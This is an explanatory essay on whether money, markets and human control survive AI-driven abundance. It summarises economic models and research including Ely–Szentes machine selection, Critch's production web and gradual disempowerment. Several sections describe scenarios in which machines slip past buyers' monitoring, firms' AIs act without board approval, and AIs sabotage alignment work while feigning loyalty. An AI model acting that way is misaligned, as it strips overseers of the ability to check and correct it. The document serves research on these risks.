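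The remark about mass and energy is a different claim, because a currency redeemable for a fixed amount of electricity would still be money. In October Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that he expected currency to be measured in the fundamental quantities of physics. OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk predice el fin del dólar y del euro* objects that a watt measures power and a tonne measures mass, and neither indicates what a product is worth. Mises's objection to labour time also applies to energy, since the energy used to make a product doesn't reflect how much of a rare metal it uses up.

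Musk's own proposals also rely on money. When Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* asked him how people would live after AI took their jobs, he said that the US Treasury should send them cheques. She answered that this would cause inflation, but he thought deflation was more likely because output would grow faster than the money supply. If the money supply rose by 20% while output doubled, and people spent each dollar as often as before, prices would fall by 40% (1.2/2 = 0.6). The cheques would be useful only because shops still charged for things. In this forecast, prices and firms could continue as before even though people no longer earned wages.

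Economists have mostly replied with lists like Hibbard's. In The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make Money Obsolete*, Peter Earle of the American Institute for Economic Research lists centrally located land, the time of surgeons and performers, and electricity at peak hours as things that would stay scarce. He adds that people would still need to insure against risks, borrow, and pay extra for faster service. Some of the things he lists would remain scarce however good machines became, such as a singer's time if the audience wants that singer in the room. Others depend on what machines can do, since a surgeon's time would matter much less if a robot operated equally well.

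Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University, takes Musk's idea seriously but doubts its timing. In an interview in Gudmundsson's *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (2026), he compares Musk with Marx. Unlike Marx, Musk expects private companies to end the need for money by accumulating capital until there is enough for everyone.

### What abundance does to the price of a scarce input

The lists establish that something would stay scarce, but not how much it would matter. People might spend 1% of their income on the things that machines cannot multiply, or nearly all of it. Economists can compare these cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

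*Y* = [*aN*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*M*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Y* is output, *N* is land, *M* is machines and *a* is the initial weight on land. The elasticity σ measures how readily producers replace one input with the other. If land becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, they use about σ% less land per machine. When each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, land's share of total income is

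*aN*^ρ / [*aN*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*M*^ρ].

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *N* and *M* both start at 1, so landowners receive 10% of income. The number of machines then rises 100-fold while land stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and land's share becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 92%. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and the share becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 10), or about 1%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Total output | Land's share of income | Rent on each plot | Earnings of each machine |
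|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 times as high | 92% | 84 times as high | down 99% |
| 1 | 63 times as high | 10% | 63 times as high | down 37% |
| 2 | 83 times as high | 1% | 9 times as high | down 9% |

When σ is 0.5, machines are a poor replacement for land. A second tractor helps a farmer a little and a hundredth does almost nothing, so farmers compete for fields and landowners collect nearly everything. Output could never exceed ten times its starting level, however many machines the farmers had. When σ is 2, machines can do much of what land did, perhaps by growing food in towers, and a shortage of land hardly limits production.

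Measured in goods, land becomes more expensive in every row. Even when its share falls to 1%, output has grown so much that the rent on each plot is nine times what it was before. Earle is therefore right that abundance makes the remaining scarce things more valuable. But if the elasticity is high, Goertzel could still be right that those things would matter little to most people.

Nobody knows what the elasticity would be after a Singularity, and it would differ between uses. In rich countries, farmland's share of income has fallen a long way since 1800, although the amount of land has hardly changed. Fertiliser and machinery have substituted for some land, and people now spend a smaller share of their income on food. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding substitutes for scarce inputs, which would raise σ, but this would not help someone who wanted a particular view of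 the sea.

### How quickly robots could build robots

A 100-fold rise in machines takes a little under seven doublings. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how long each doubling would take if AI could do all the work that people do. He combined US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by putting its output back into production.

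Suppose, for example, that assembling a machine takes half a machine-year of work and two tonnes of steel, and that making each tonne of steel takes a quarter of a machine-year. Each new machine then takes one machine-year of work in total. A stock of 100 machines, with 50 doing assembly and 50 making steel, doubles in a year. If half of the machines make things for people instead, the stock grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months.

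Binder's calculation for 402 industries produced a similar result. Output doubles roughly every year if the economy reinvests everything, and every 20 months if it reinvests half. The doubling time was still well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changed it, because they are a small part of total output. He also calculated that a $30,000 robot running day and night in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks.

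As Hanson had also argued, a shortage of workers holds back today's economy. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Growth would be slower in the first years, and they would not feel like abundance. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. In his model, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and people would probably want other things by then.

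Binder does not think raw materials would stop the expansion. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers from the other 19 tasks could move to that one.

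The estimate relies on American production methods of 2017, which suited human workers, so redesigned factories might do better. It also assumes that every industry can keep expanding in step with the others, which robot makers are not yet close to doing. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, with production doubling every six months. But the current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, would limit production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent growth rate, manufacturers would reach that limit in two and a half years.

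Researchers at Forethought, who published the essay *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025, expect growth to speed up as technology improves. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in which AI systems first direct human workers, then run factories that reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally build products with atomic precision. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. That would need manufacturing technology that nobody has built, whereas Binder's yearly doubling needs only AI that can do human work with present methods.

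### Energy and the speed of light

People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use grew in proportion to the economy, these are the times it would take to reach some natural limits:

| Power supply | Terawatts | Doublings from today | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 13 | 195 years | 13 years | 13 months |
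| A millionth of the Sun's output | 380 million | 24 | 360 years | 24 years | 2 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44 | 660 years | 44 years | 3 years 8 months |

The middle row shows Musk's target for AI, a millionth of the Sun's power. According to Business Today, he said this would support far more than a million times the intelligence of all humanity. That much power is about 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so most of the collectors would have to be in space.

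After 44 doublings, the economy would be using the Sun's whole output and would have to use other stars to keep growing. If it doubled every month, it would reach that limit in 44 months, but even light would take more than 50 months to reach the nearest star, which is over four light years away.

Expansion at the speed of light would still be slow compared with exponential growth. After *t* years, the economy could fill at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, whose volume is proportional to *t*³. That volume grows at a rate of 3/*t*, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years, when the next doubling would take another 260 years. Singularity Weblog's *Limiting Factors* counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light years. At that density, an economy that began with one star and doubled its number of stars every 15 years would reach the light-speed limit after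 about 270 years.

Faster growth would thus bring the limit sooner. Energy could be very cheap while solar collectors were multiplying. Once they surrounded the Sun, energy would be fixed in supply, like the land in the production function, and might account for most of the economy's income.

### Growth in value without growth in energy

The usual reply to such calculations is that an economy can become more valuable without using more energy. A better song takes no more electricity to play than a worse one, and a better drug may weigh the same as the one it replaces. Most of the growth that matters to people might come from improvements like these.

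Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* accepts that using energy more efficiently could extend growth for a time, but estimates that efficiency can improve only about twofold, which would take roughly 70 years at the typical rate of 1% a year. Activities that use little energy also cannot grow forever while the energy supply is constant, because some part of the economy will always depend on energy. If spending on energy shrank to a billionth of all income, one moderately rich person could buy the world's entire supply. Other people need energy to stay alive, so they would bid the price back up.

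Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, answered the argument about value by supposing that the economy kept doubling every 15 years for another 10,000 years, which would make it grow by a factor of 10^200. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's calculation that, with roughly 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Hanson doubted that even virtual reality could make life so good. In *The Age of Em*, he wrote that such gains in value seem impossible for minds like ours, according to Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*.

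His qualification about human-like minds matters. The blog Cold Takes argues that if growth continued at 2% a year, every atom in the galaxy would eventually have to support a person having a perfect year. After another 1,200 years, each of those years would have to be about 20 billion times better. The blog calls this conceivable, but only for forms of life very different from humans. The economist Bryan Caplan disputes that physics sets such a limit, though a participant in a discussion of *This can't go on* could name nobody else who did.

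Hanson's argument is strong over thousands of years but has little bearing on the next hundred. People might be able to get a million times as much value from the same amount of energy, which would be enough to transform ordinary life.

### Goods that depend on other people not having them

People may also want things that no amount of energy could supply to everyone. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes expected living standards in rich countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century. He thought this would satisfy people's absolute needs, and that they might work only 15 hours a week. But he also described needs that people feel only because satisfying them lifts them above others, and he thought these might be insatiable.

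In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how few people have them. A quiet beach stops being quiet once everyone can afford to go there, and a degree is less help in getting the best jobs when all the applicants have one.

Suppose that 100 families want one of ten houses on a lake. If every family's income rises tenfold, they can all bid ten times as much, so the price rises tenfold and the same ten families live there. If bread has meanwhile become a thousand times cheaper, each house costs 10,000 times as many loaves as before, even though the houses are no better.

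The Daily Economy's *Even Elon's Techno-Utopia Won't Make Money Meaningless* predicts that very rich people would spend mainly on such goods, including homes in desirable neighbourhoods, exclusive schools, clubs and political influence. One of Goertzel's readers made the related point in 2012 that scarcity has already ended for billionaires, in the sense that they can buy any ordinary thing they want, but many of them still compete for wealth and power.

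Positional goods will stay scarce as long as people care about rank, but money would not necessarily buy them. There can be only one world chess champion, for example, and no federation sells the title. People can also invent new contests, so someone who will never own a lake house might be the best in the world at an obscure game.

### Aschenbrenner on gold, real estate and Nvidia

In November 2026 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, tried to work out which assets would survive abundance. In a 167-page letter to his investors, he predicted that superintelligence would arrive by 2028 unless governments banned it, and that about $500 trillion of wealth could disappear. That is roughly what all the world's households own, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*.

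Aschenbrenner thought that AI might make it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, quotes his conclusion that gold would become plentiful and its price would collapse. In the production function, land becomes more expensive because its quantity is fixed. Gold would instead be like machines, whose quantity can increase, if spacecraft could bring back as much as people wanted. The forecast therefore depends on the cost of those spacecraft.

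His forecast for real estate is weaker. Suppose a house sells for $1 million, with $400,000 for the building and $600,000 for the location. If robots cut construction costs by 90%, the house is worth $640,000, and richer buyers might then bid more for the location. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depends on locations losing value too. He says they would, because robots could build anything anywhere. But robots could not make people move to the new places, and a column in Hindustan Times, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, objects that people will surely still want to live near one another.

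Aschenbrenner argued that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earns very high profits because few people can design such chips and the software that runs on them. If AI could do that work, Nvidia's expertise would be "as obsolete as mathematicians", in the translation of *La superinteligencia artificial hará que el oro pierda todo su valor* from Independent en Español. He doubted that the company could survive in its current form for more than a few years. Somebody would still have to make the chips, which might remain scarce for much longer than the ability to design them.

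He said he would most like to own the *Mona Lisa* for the long term, because machines could copy the painting but not its history.

None of this is a forecast that money will end. Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to reach an annual revenue rate of as much as $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Only the owners of the assets would lose the $500 trillion. If gold and houses became cheap because there were more of them, buyers would gain.

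Aschenbrenner also benefits if investors believe him. Anthropic is one of his fund's largest investments, and he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. Shares in a small computing company that the letter recommended rose by more than half after it leaked. The fund had lost about 65% in the third quarter, when its bets on memory-chip makers failed, but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Musk agreed that superintelligence and robots would far surpass people but said the exact timing mattered greatly for investment. The economist Ben Golub thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated how expensive and difficult it would be to deploy robots quickly, according to *Изтекло писмо разбуни инвеститорите*, a Bulgarian news report.

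### Why scarcity does not require a market

Andersson says that as long as several people want something and there is not enough for all of them, somebody must decide who gets to use it. Hibbard and Earle go further and conclude that money would survive as the way to decide, but this does not follow from scarcity alone.

The ten lake houses could go to the highest bidders, to families chosen by lottery, to families with sick children, or to each of the 100 families in turn for about five weeks a year. The United States has used several rules to allocate radio frequencies. Officials first awarded licences after comparing the applicants at hearings, then held lotteries for some of them in the 1980s, and began to auction them in 1994. The frequencies were scarce under all three rules. Hospitals never have enough donated kidneys either, but nearly every country forbids their sale and allocates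 them through waiting lists.

Earle acknowledges that queues, quotas and official decisions can replace prices, but he thinks they ration goods less efficiently and hide the scarcity. A family that cares a lot about the lake can offer more for it, while a lottery would give that family the same chance as any other. But a family may also bid high just because it is rich, and a planner that predicted people's wants accurately would need bids less and could manage scarce materials with shadow prices. Binder's own model of the build-out has a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity.

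Showing that prices would still be useful does not show that capitalism would survive. Tomas Pueyo, in *AI*, imagines a world in which machines do all the work but land, energy and raw materials are still limited. AIs that served people would need to know whether to build more beaches or mine more gold, and people could tell them by spending money. Pueyo concludes that capitalism is very unlikely to disappear. But people could give AIs the same information under an arrangement like Lange's, in which a public agency owned every machine, gave each person an equal monthly allowance of points, and charged more points for whatever was in short supply.

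## An economy of firms that serves no people, 2014 to 2025

Pueyo's AIs would build beaches because people kept paying for them. But firms already sell much of their output to other firms, and the definition of a market doesn't require the final buyer to be a person. Prices, private ownership and profit-seeking firms could all survive a Singularity even if the economy stopped producing anything for people.

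In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the extreme possibility that competition between machine minds would favour collections of specialised modules that work without experiencing anything. The result would be a society far richer and more intricate than ours but with no conscious beings, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) cite this in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an early version of their own concern. Nobody would benefit from Bostrom's society, but an economy could also leave people out while serving AIs able to enjoy it. People would lose out in both cases, and the arguments about how this might happen do not depend on whether machines have feelings.

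### Replacing everyone in the company, then its customers

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he called "inspired by" Land, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, described how ordinary companies might reach such a point. His example is a battery company in which everyone involved at first wants something besides profit. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Once algorithms and robots replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, only the shareholders and the customers still connect the company to anything a person wants.

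Alexander then imagined software replacing the shareholders. In 2016 an experimental fund called the DAO let its members vote on investments through software, without managers. He expected somebody to eventually combine such a fund with a program that chose the investments. This fund would avoid the fees that human managers charge, so it might grow by taking business from them.

Human customers are the last to be replaced, when the company stops selling batteries for family cars and sells them instead for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Once this has happened everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that sell to one another. They build mines, roads and robots, and the statistics show rapid growth.

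The earlier replacements all make the company more profitable. Replacing the customers is harder to explain, because somebody else has to be willing to pay. Alexander's simplest answer was a loop of two companies, one that needs steel to make mining robots and one that needs mining robots to make steel. The loop doesn't need human customers, and it grows faster without them. Suppose each robot digs enough ore for 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out at the end of the year, and building a robot takes 10 tonnes. A hundred robots yield 1,200 tonnes, enough to build 120 robots for the next year, and those yield enough to build 144 for the year after. If people bought 200 tonnes in the first year, the remaining steel would only replace the original 100 robots.

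But Alexander doubted that anyone would start such a loop on purpose. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so he expected every order to lead back to something a person wants. He expected share ownership to lead back to people too. A fund may own a fund that owns a company, but people put in the original money and should remain the "stockholders of last resort".

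He could imagine human purposes dropping out of the economy only by accident. If a hundred layers of companies lie between a mine and a shopper, and each meets the next one's needs slightly imperfectly, the mine may end up doing something no shopper wants. If each layer were 99% accurate and the errors compounded, only 37% of the original purpose would remain. Today's markets correct such errors when customers refuse to buy, so the errors would compound only where nobody checked the final product. People might also create AIs with purposes of their own, as when a philanthropist endows one to pursue mathematics, but such an AI would have only the influence its money could buy.

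Alexander worried more about companies that kept their human shareholders and became superhumanly good at making money. They would find loopholes in regulations, and an instruction to maximize shareholder value doesn't require keeping the shareholders alive. But he did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it.

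### Where the demand would come from

The first reader to comment on Alexander's essay objected that managers and investors could be replaced but consumers could not. Even if automation ruined nearly everyone, a few million extremely rich owners would still want things. A more common version of the objection is that firms will go bankrupt once robots have replaced all their workers, because nobody will have wages to spend.

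Firms are customers too, so this conclusion does not follow. When a company buys a machine to expand production, economists count the purchase as part of final demand, just as they count a family's bread. In the steel loop, every tonne of steel and every robot has a buyer. Binder's economy likewise grows fastest when it reinvests all of its output and people consume nothing. Demand can still collapse if firms hoard their income, as they do in recessions, but this can happen whether their customers are people or machines.

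The objection has more force during the transition. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation earns enough to pay for its own expansion without savings from human wages. In its model, artificial labour does the work of employees and, like capital, adds to the income that finances more machines. Until that income is large enough, automated firms need human savings, so cutting wages could slow automation.

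Somebody also has to want the return on all this investment. Human owners will presumably want to spend some of it eventually, so owners who never spend will come to hold most of the capital, as in Land's argument about selection. Firms also need customers with money, but those customers could be machines. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which unionised robots become legal persons in 2030, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and share prices mostly reflect industries in which robots serve robots.

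### Ely and Szentes on machines that make machines

Alexander thought an economy could stop serving human purposes only by accident. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024) tried to show in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* that a small accident would be enough. In their model, the economy can end up producing nothing for people even though people own all the firms and electricity and can unplug any machine. This can happen when markets are perfectly competitive and no machine has a plan.

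The model has three goods, which are hardware *H*, electricity *E* and consumption goods *C*. Production is

*C* + *H′* = *F*(*H*, *E*),

where *H′* is the new hardware. Machines last for one round, so the economy has to replace all of them every time. The supply of electricity is fixed. The best plan for people is therefore the one that makes *F*(*H*, *E*) − *H* as large as possible.

Suppose, for example, that output is 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) and there are 100 units of electricity.

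| Machines in use | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People can consume the most when there are 100 machines. Adding more raises total output but lowers consumption, because the machines share a fixed supply of electricity and each one still needs replacing. With 300 machines, the economy is 50% larger than with 100, but it produces only machines.

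An AI in this model is a program with a single number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, including the program, and uses the remaining electricity to make consumption goods. In the best economy, every machine has *h* = 1, receives one unit of electricity, and makes one copy and one unit of goods. A machine with *h* = 1.5 would make 1.5 copies and only half a unit of goods. Ely and Szentes ask what happens if a programming error creates a few such machines.

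If buyers can read every program, the market can keep the error from spreading. Suppose that machines with *h* = 1 sell for one unit of goods and buyers pay nothing for machines with a higher *h*. The owner of a machine with *h* = 1.5 would spend one unit on electricity to make half a unit of goods and some worthless copies, so she leaves it unplugged and it makes no copies. Buyers also have to pay less for machines with a higher *h*, because if all machines sold for the same price, she would lose nothing by running hers.

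If buyers know nothing about the programs, they pay the same for every machine and give each the same electricity. A machine with *h* = 1.5 then leaves 1.5 times as many copies as its neighbours each round, and after ten rounds it has about 58 descendants for every one of theirs. In the only stable outcome, all 300 machines make only machines. Neither electricity nor machines then lead to anything a person would buy, so both have a price of zero and people's property is worth nothing, although they still own everything.

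### Why a small deviation escapes the market

In the third version of the model, buyers have some information. Before buying a machine, they see a reading of how many copies the previous generation made, plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. A good machine can give any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, so buyers treat all readings in that range alike. Suppose they are as harsh as possible and destroy every machine with a reading above 1 + *a*. A machine with program *h* then leaves at least

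*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies per round, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. If the result is above 1 for some value of *h*, a machine with that program will spread.

For *h* = 1.01, the first factor is a gain of 0.01. The second factor is a penalty. The reading crosses the limit only if the error is within 0.01 of its maximum, which almost never happens if errors become rarer as they get larger and their frequency falls to zero at the maximum. Making the deviation ten times smaller reduces the gain tenfold but the penalty a hundredfold, because a narrower range of errors would expose the machine and errors in that range are also rarer. The penalty is therefore on the order of the deviation squared, or 0.0001 for a deviation of 1%.

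The next table assumes that errors are most common around zero and become steadily rarer towards the maximum.

| Largest error in a reading | Extra copies | Chance of exposure | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | 1% | 0.005% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 machines | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 machines | 1% | 2% | −1% |
| 0.05 machines | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Doubling the accuracy from the second row to the third makes the 1% deviation die out, but a deviation of 0.1% still spreads. Ely and Szentes show that a small enough deviation spreads at any accuracy short of perfection. The slope of the growth formula is *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h·g*(1 + *a* − *h*), where *g* is the density of the error. At *h* = 1 the first term is one and the second is zero, so raising *h* slightly always increases growth. They conclude that the only stable outcome is again the economy with zero consumption. A stray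 machine that made goods instead of copies would not change this, because it would leave fewer descendants than the others.

### What the result depends on

The theorem doesn't establish how fast the economy would go wrong. With errors of up to 0.1 machines, the most successful deviation grows by about 0.5% per round and takes 140 rounds to double. With errors of up to 0.01 machines, doubling takes about 14,000 rounds. Growth could be faster if buyers were less strict, but better monitoring clearly slows it. The time this allows depends on the length of a round, since 140 rounds could take 140 years for factories and six days for software that copied itself every hour.

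Ely and Szentes write that the slightest departure from transparency is enough, but their proof also requires errors to become smoothly rarer as they approach the maximum size. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 1% extra copies would have a 5% chance of exposure. Strict buyers would then eliminate it, and the good economy would be stable.

Their buyers also see only one reading and cannot look at the program. Engineers can already catch any copying error by comparing the copied program with the original bit by bit. The theorem applies better to AIs that train or revise their successors, because a successor meant to be different cannot be checked this way.

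The danger that human consumption falls to zero also depends on the electricity supply being fixed. If the supply can expand, machines that keep all their output can grow without taking anything from machines that serve people. Suppose machines that hand over a tenth of their yearly gains grow by 9% a year, and machines that keep everything grow by 10%. Starting from 1% of the total, the second kind would need about 500 years to catch up, and people would receive more every year until then. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for an economy in which AIs own capital but respect human property. The human-owned share shrinks towards zero, but people need not become poorer. Human consumption could again fall to zero once growth reaches a limit, such as the output of the Sun, and the two kinds of machine have to compete for a fixed supply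 of energy.

The biggest omission is that nobody in the model can do anything except buy, sell and use electricity. An owner can't rewrite a program. If machines sell for as much as the goods they displace, she has no reason to try, because she can sell the extra copies to the next buyer. But a government could see total consumption fall from 100 to 90, long before it reached zero, and order firms to go back to an earlier program. It would need to have kept one that worked, and to stop firms from moving to a country with looser rules.

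Private firms might not pay to check their AI systems enough unless the law required it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a firm gains from using AI systems it has not verified, while other people bear much of the risk of a catastrophe. It warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively but humans have little control, unless firms share ways of verifying AI and pay for the harm it may cause.

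### Selection in markets of language models

The mutations in the Ely–Szentes model are blind, since no machine tries to deceive its buyers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested whether blind changes can produce harmful traits in real AI systems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They put 20 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a market for arithmetic and gave each a slightly different standing instruction. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instruction was a random rewrite of a successful agent's. No agent knew the rules, remembered earlier rounds or learned how it had done.

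In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers were free but agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working saved money but made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs with this rule, the whole final population descended from one starting agent. Without any selection, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewriting did not cause the fall.

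The experiment shows that selection can destroy something useful without any AI intending it. But this happened in a market that the researchers had set up so that customers paid in full for wrong answers. In the other market, where errors were penalized, selection produced accurate agents. That result supports the usual case for markets when customers can tell good work from bad.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses language models to study what happens when serving people slows a firm's growth. Its AI farmers grow either hops or barley and have to trade to make beer. Each then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. A written constitution guides each farmer's decisions, and the AI revises it between rounds. In the simplest version, the constitution's instruction is to give humans at least half of the beer. A selfish farm can therefore invest twice as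 much and acquire new farms twice as fast.

Farms that simply shared soon disappeared. Sharing lasted longer when farms refused to trade with selfish partners, and longer still when they also refused anyone who tolerated such partners. But the strictest farms cut themselves off from most trade once they became a minority, so sharing then collapsed more steeply. The most durable farms shared their beer and excluded others only while farms like them were a large majority.

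Chassang assumes that humans have lost all control and that trading partners can read each other's constitutions. He also makes generosity a severe handicap, since it means giving up half of the beer. A very rich economy might support everyone on a thousandth of its output, which would be a much smaller competitive disadvantage.

### The production web

Competition could also push people out because consulting them takes too long. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described this in a story and credited the idea of the ascended economy. Software firms sell programs that recommend better business decisions, and managers find that the programs can do nearly all of their work. Fully automated companies make deals faster, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction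 and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and together with automated manufacturers they can soon make everything they need. Critch called this network the "production web".

At first people do very well. The web sells them goods at very low prices, and the workers it replaces get generous retirement packages. But its companies make deals too fast for human-run banks, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to understand what is going on. American competition law mostly addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are not worse off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the web is serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people decide the web is working against them, its facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen,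 which machines can do without.

Critch told the story again with engineers automated before managers, and a third time with banks that keep up by automating themselves. In the third version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict ones give way. He changed the details to show that competitive pressure produces the same outcome no matter who does what. Critch concluded that making each AI obey its owner might not be enough, and that companies and countries would also need ways to agree to compete less.

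High production alone doesn't explain why the companies in the story produce nothing for people. A company whose AI acted in its shareholders' interests could automate everything, grow as fast as its rivals and still pay dividends. If food became scarce, shareholders would spend their dividends on it, and some company would make money by growing it. Critch explains the outcome partly by assuming that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that only roughly amount to "maximizing production". This is a failure to make AIs do what their owners want, and competition makes it worse.

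Competition could contribute to an economy that serves no people by leaving boards less time to supervise their firms. Suppose a board discusses strategy with its automated chief executive for one day each month. If rivals can complete a hundred deals in that day, the board may tell its AI to act without asking for approval. The business lost by waiting for the board does not shrink as the economy gets richer, unlike the cost of feeding people. The board would still own the company, but it would find out about mistakes later and later.

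### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to governments and culture. They distinguished explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the less obvious control people have because they are needed. Companies have to offer wages and conditions that people will accept, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would lose a reason to treat people well, even if nobody rebelled or seized power.

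People would first lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people own and decide less of a growing economy but live well, from an absolute loss, in which they can no longer afford necessities. A relative loss could lead to an absolute one if machines outbid people for land and energy, but it would not do so automatically, as the example of expanding electricity shows.

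*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others too. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suited them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might persuade them that these changes were normal. Its proposed remedies include measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to look after their interests.

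Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. People also react to what they think is coming, as when customers withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail. He therefore expects protest and political conflict before AI has taken over most work, with different results in different countries. His historical examples support this, though conflict could also make governments hurry to automate their armies.

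### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepted that people would lose their wages, but pointed out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't require AIs to own anything, because an owner who lets an AI run her investments unsupervised can compete just as well as an AI that keeps the profits, provided the AI does what she wants. If the law let AIs earn wages, cheap copying might keep their pay near the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest.

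On this view the economy would still serve people, but perhaps very few. Davidson expected wealth and power to become much more concentrated. He thought a small group of presidents and company heads would be hard to dislodge, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and agree with one another to prevent it. He guessed that a future in which AIs obey but all people still lose control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

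Davidson's argument works better against Critch's story than against the Ely–Szentes model. People also own everything in that model, but ownership does not help them because they can neither see exactly what the machines do nor change it. Davidson assumes that AIs serve their owners faithfully, and in the model they do not. He also thinks that partial faithfulness might not last, since people would put millions of AIs to work on the problem. Those AIs would either solve it or make little progress, perhaps because they were sabotaging the work while pretending to be loyal.

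Voters are the other group that might keep firms working for people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to make AI agents accountable through companies called "A-corps", responds to the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is true as long as governments obey elections, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would once they no longer depended on their citizens. Voting rights could also change, as in the story of the unionised robots, where people end up as a minority of the electorate.

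Giving every person an AI delegate might help owners and voters keep up with automated companies. Kulveit supports the idea, but in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* he says it is not a complete solution. He adds that purely economic answers leave out where people's preferences come from. A delegate can faithfully pursue what its owner wants while advertising, entertainment and other AIs change what she wants.

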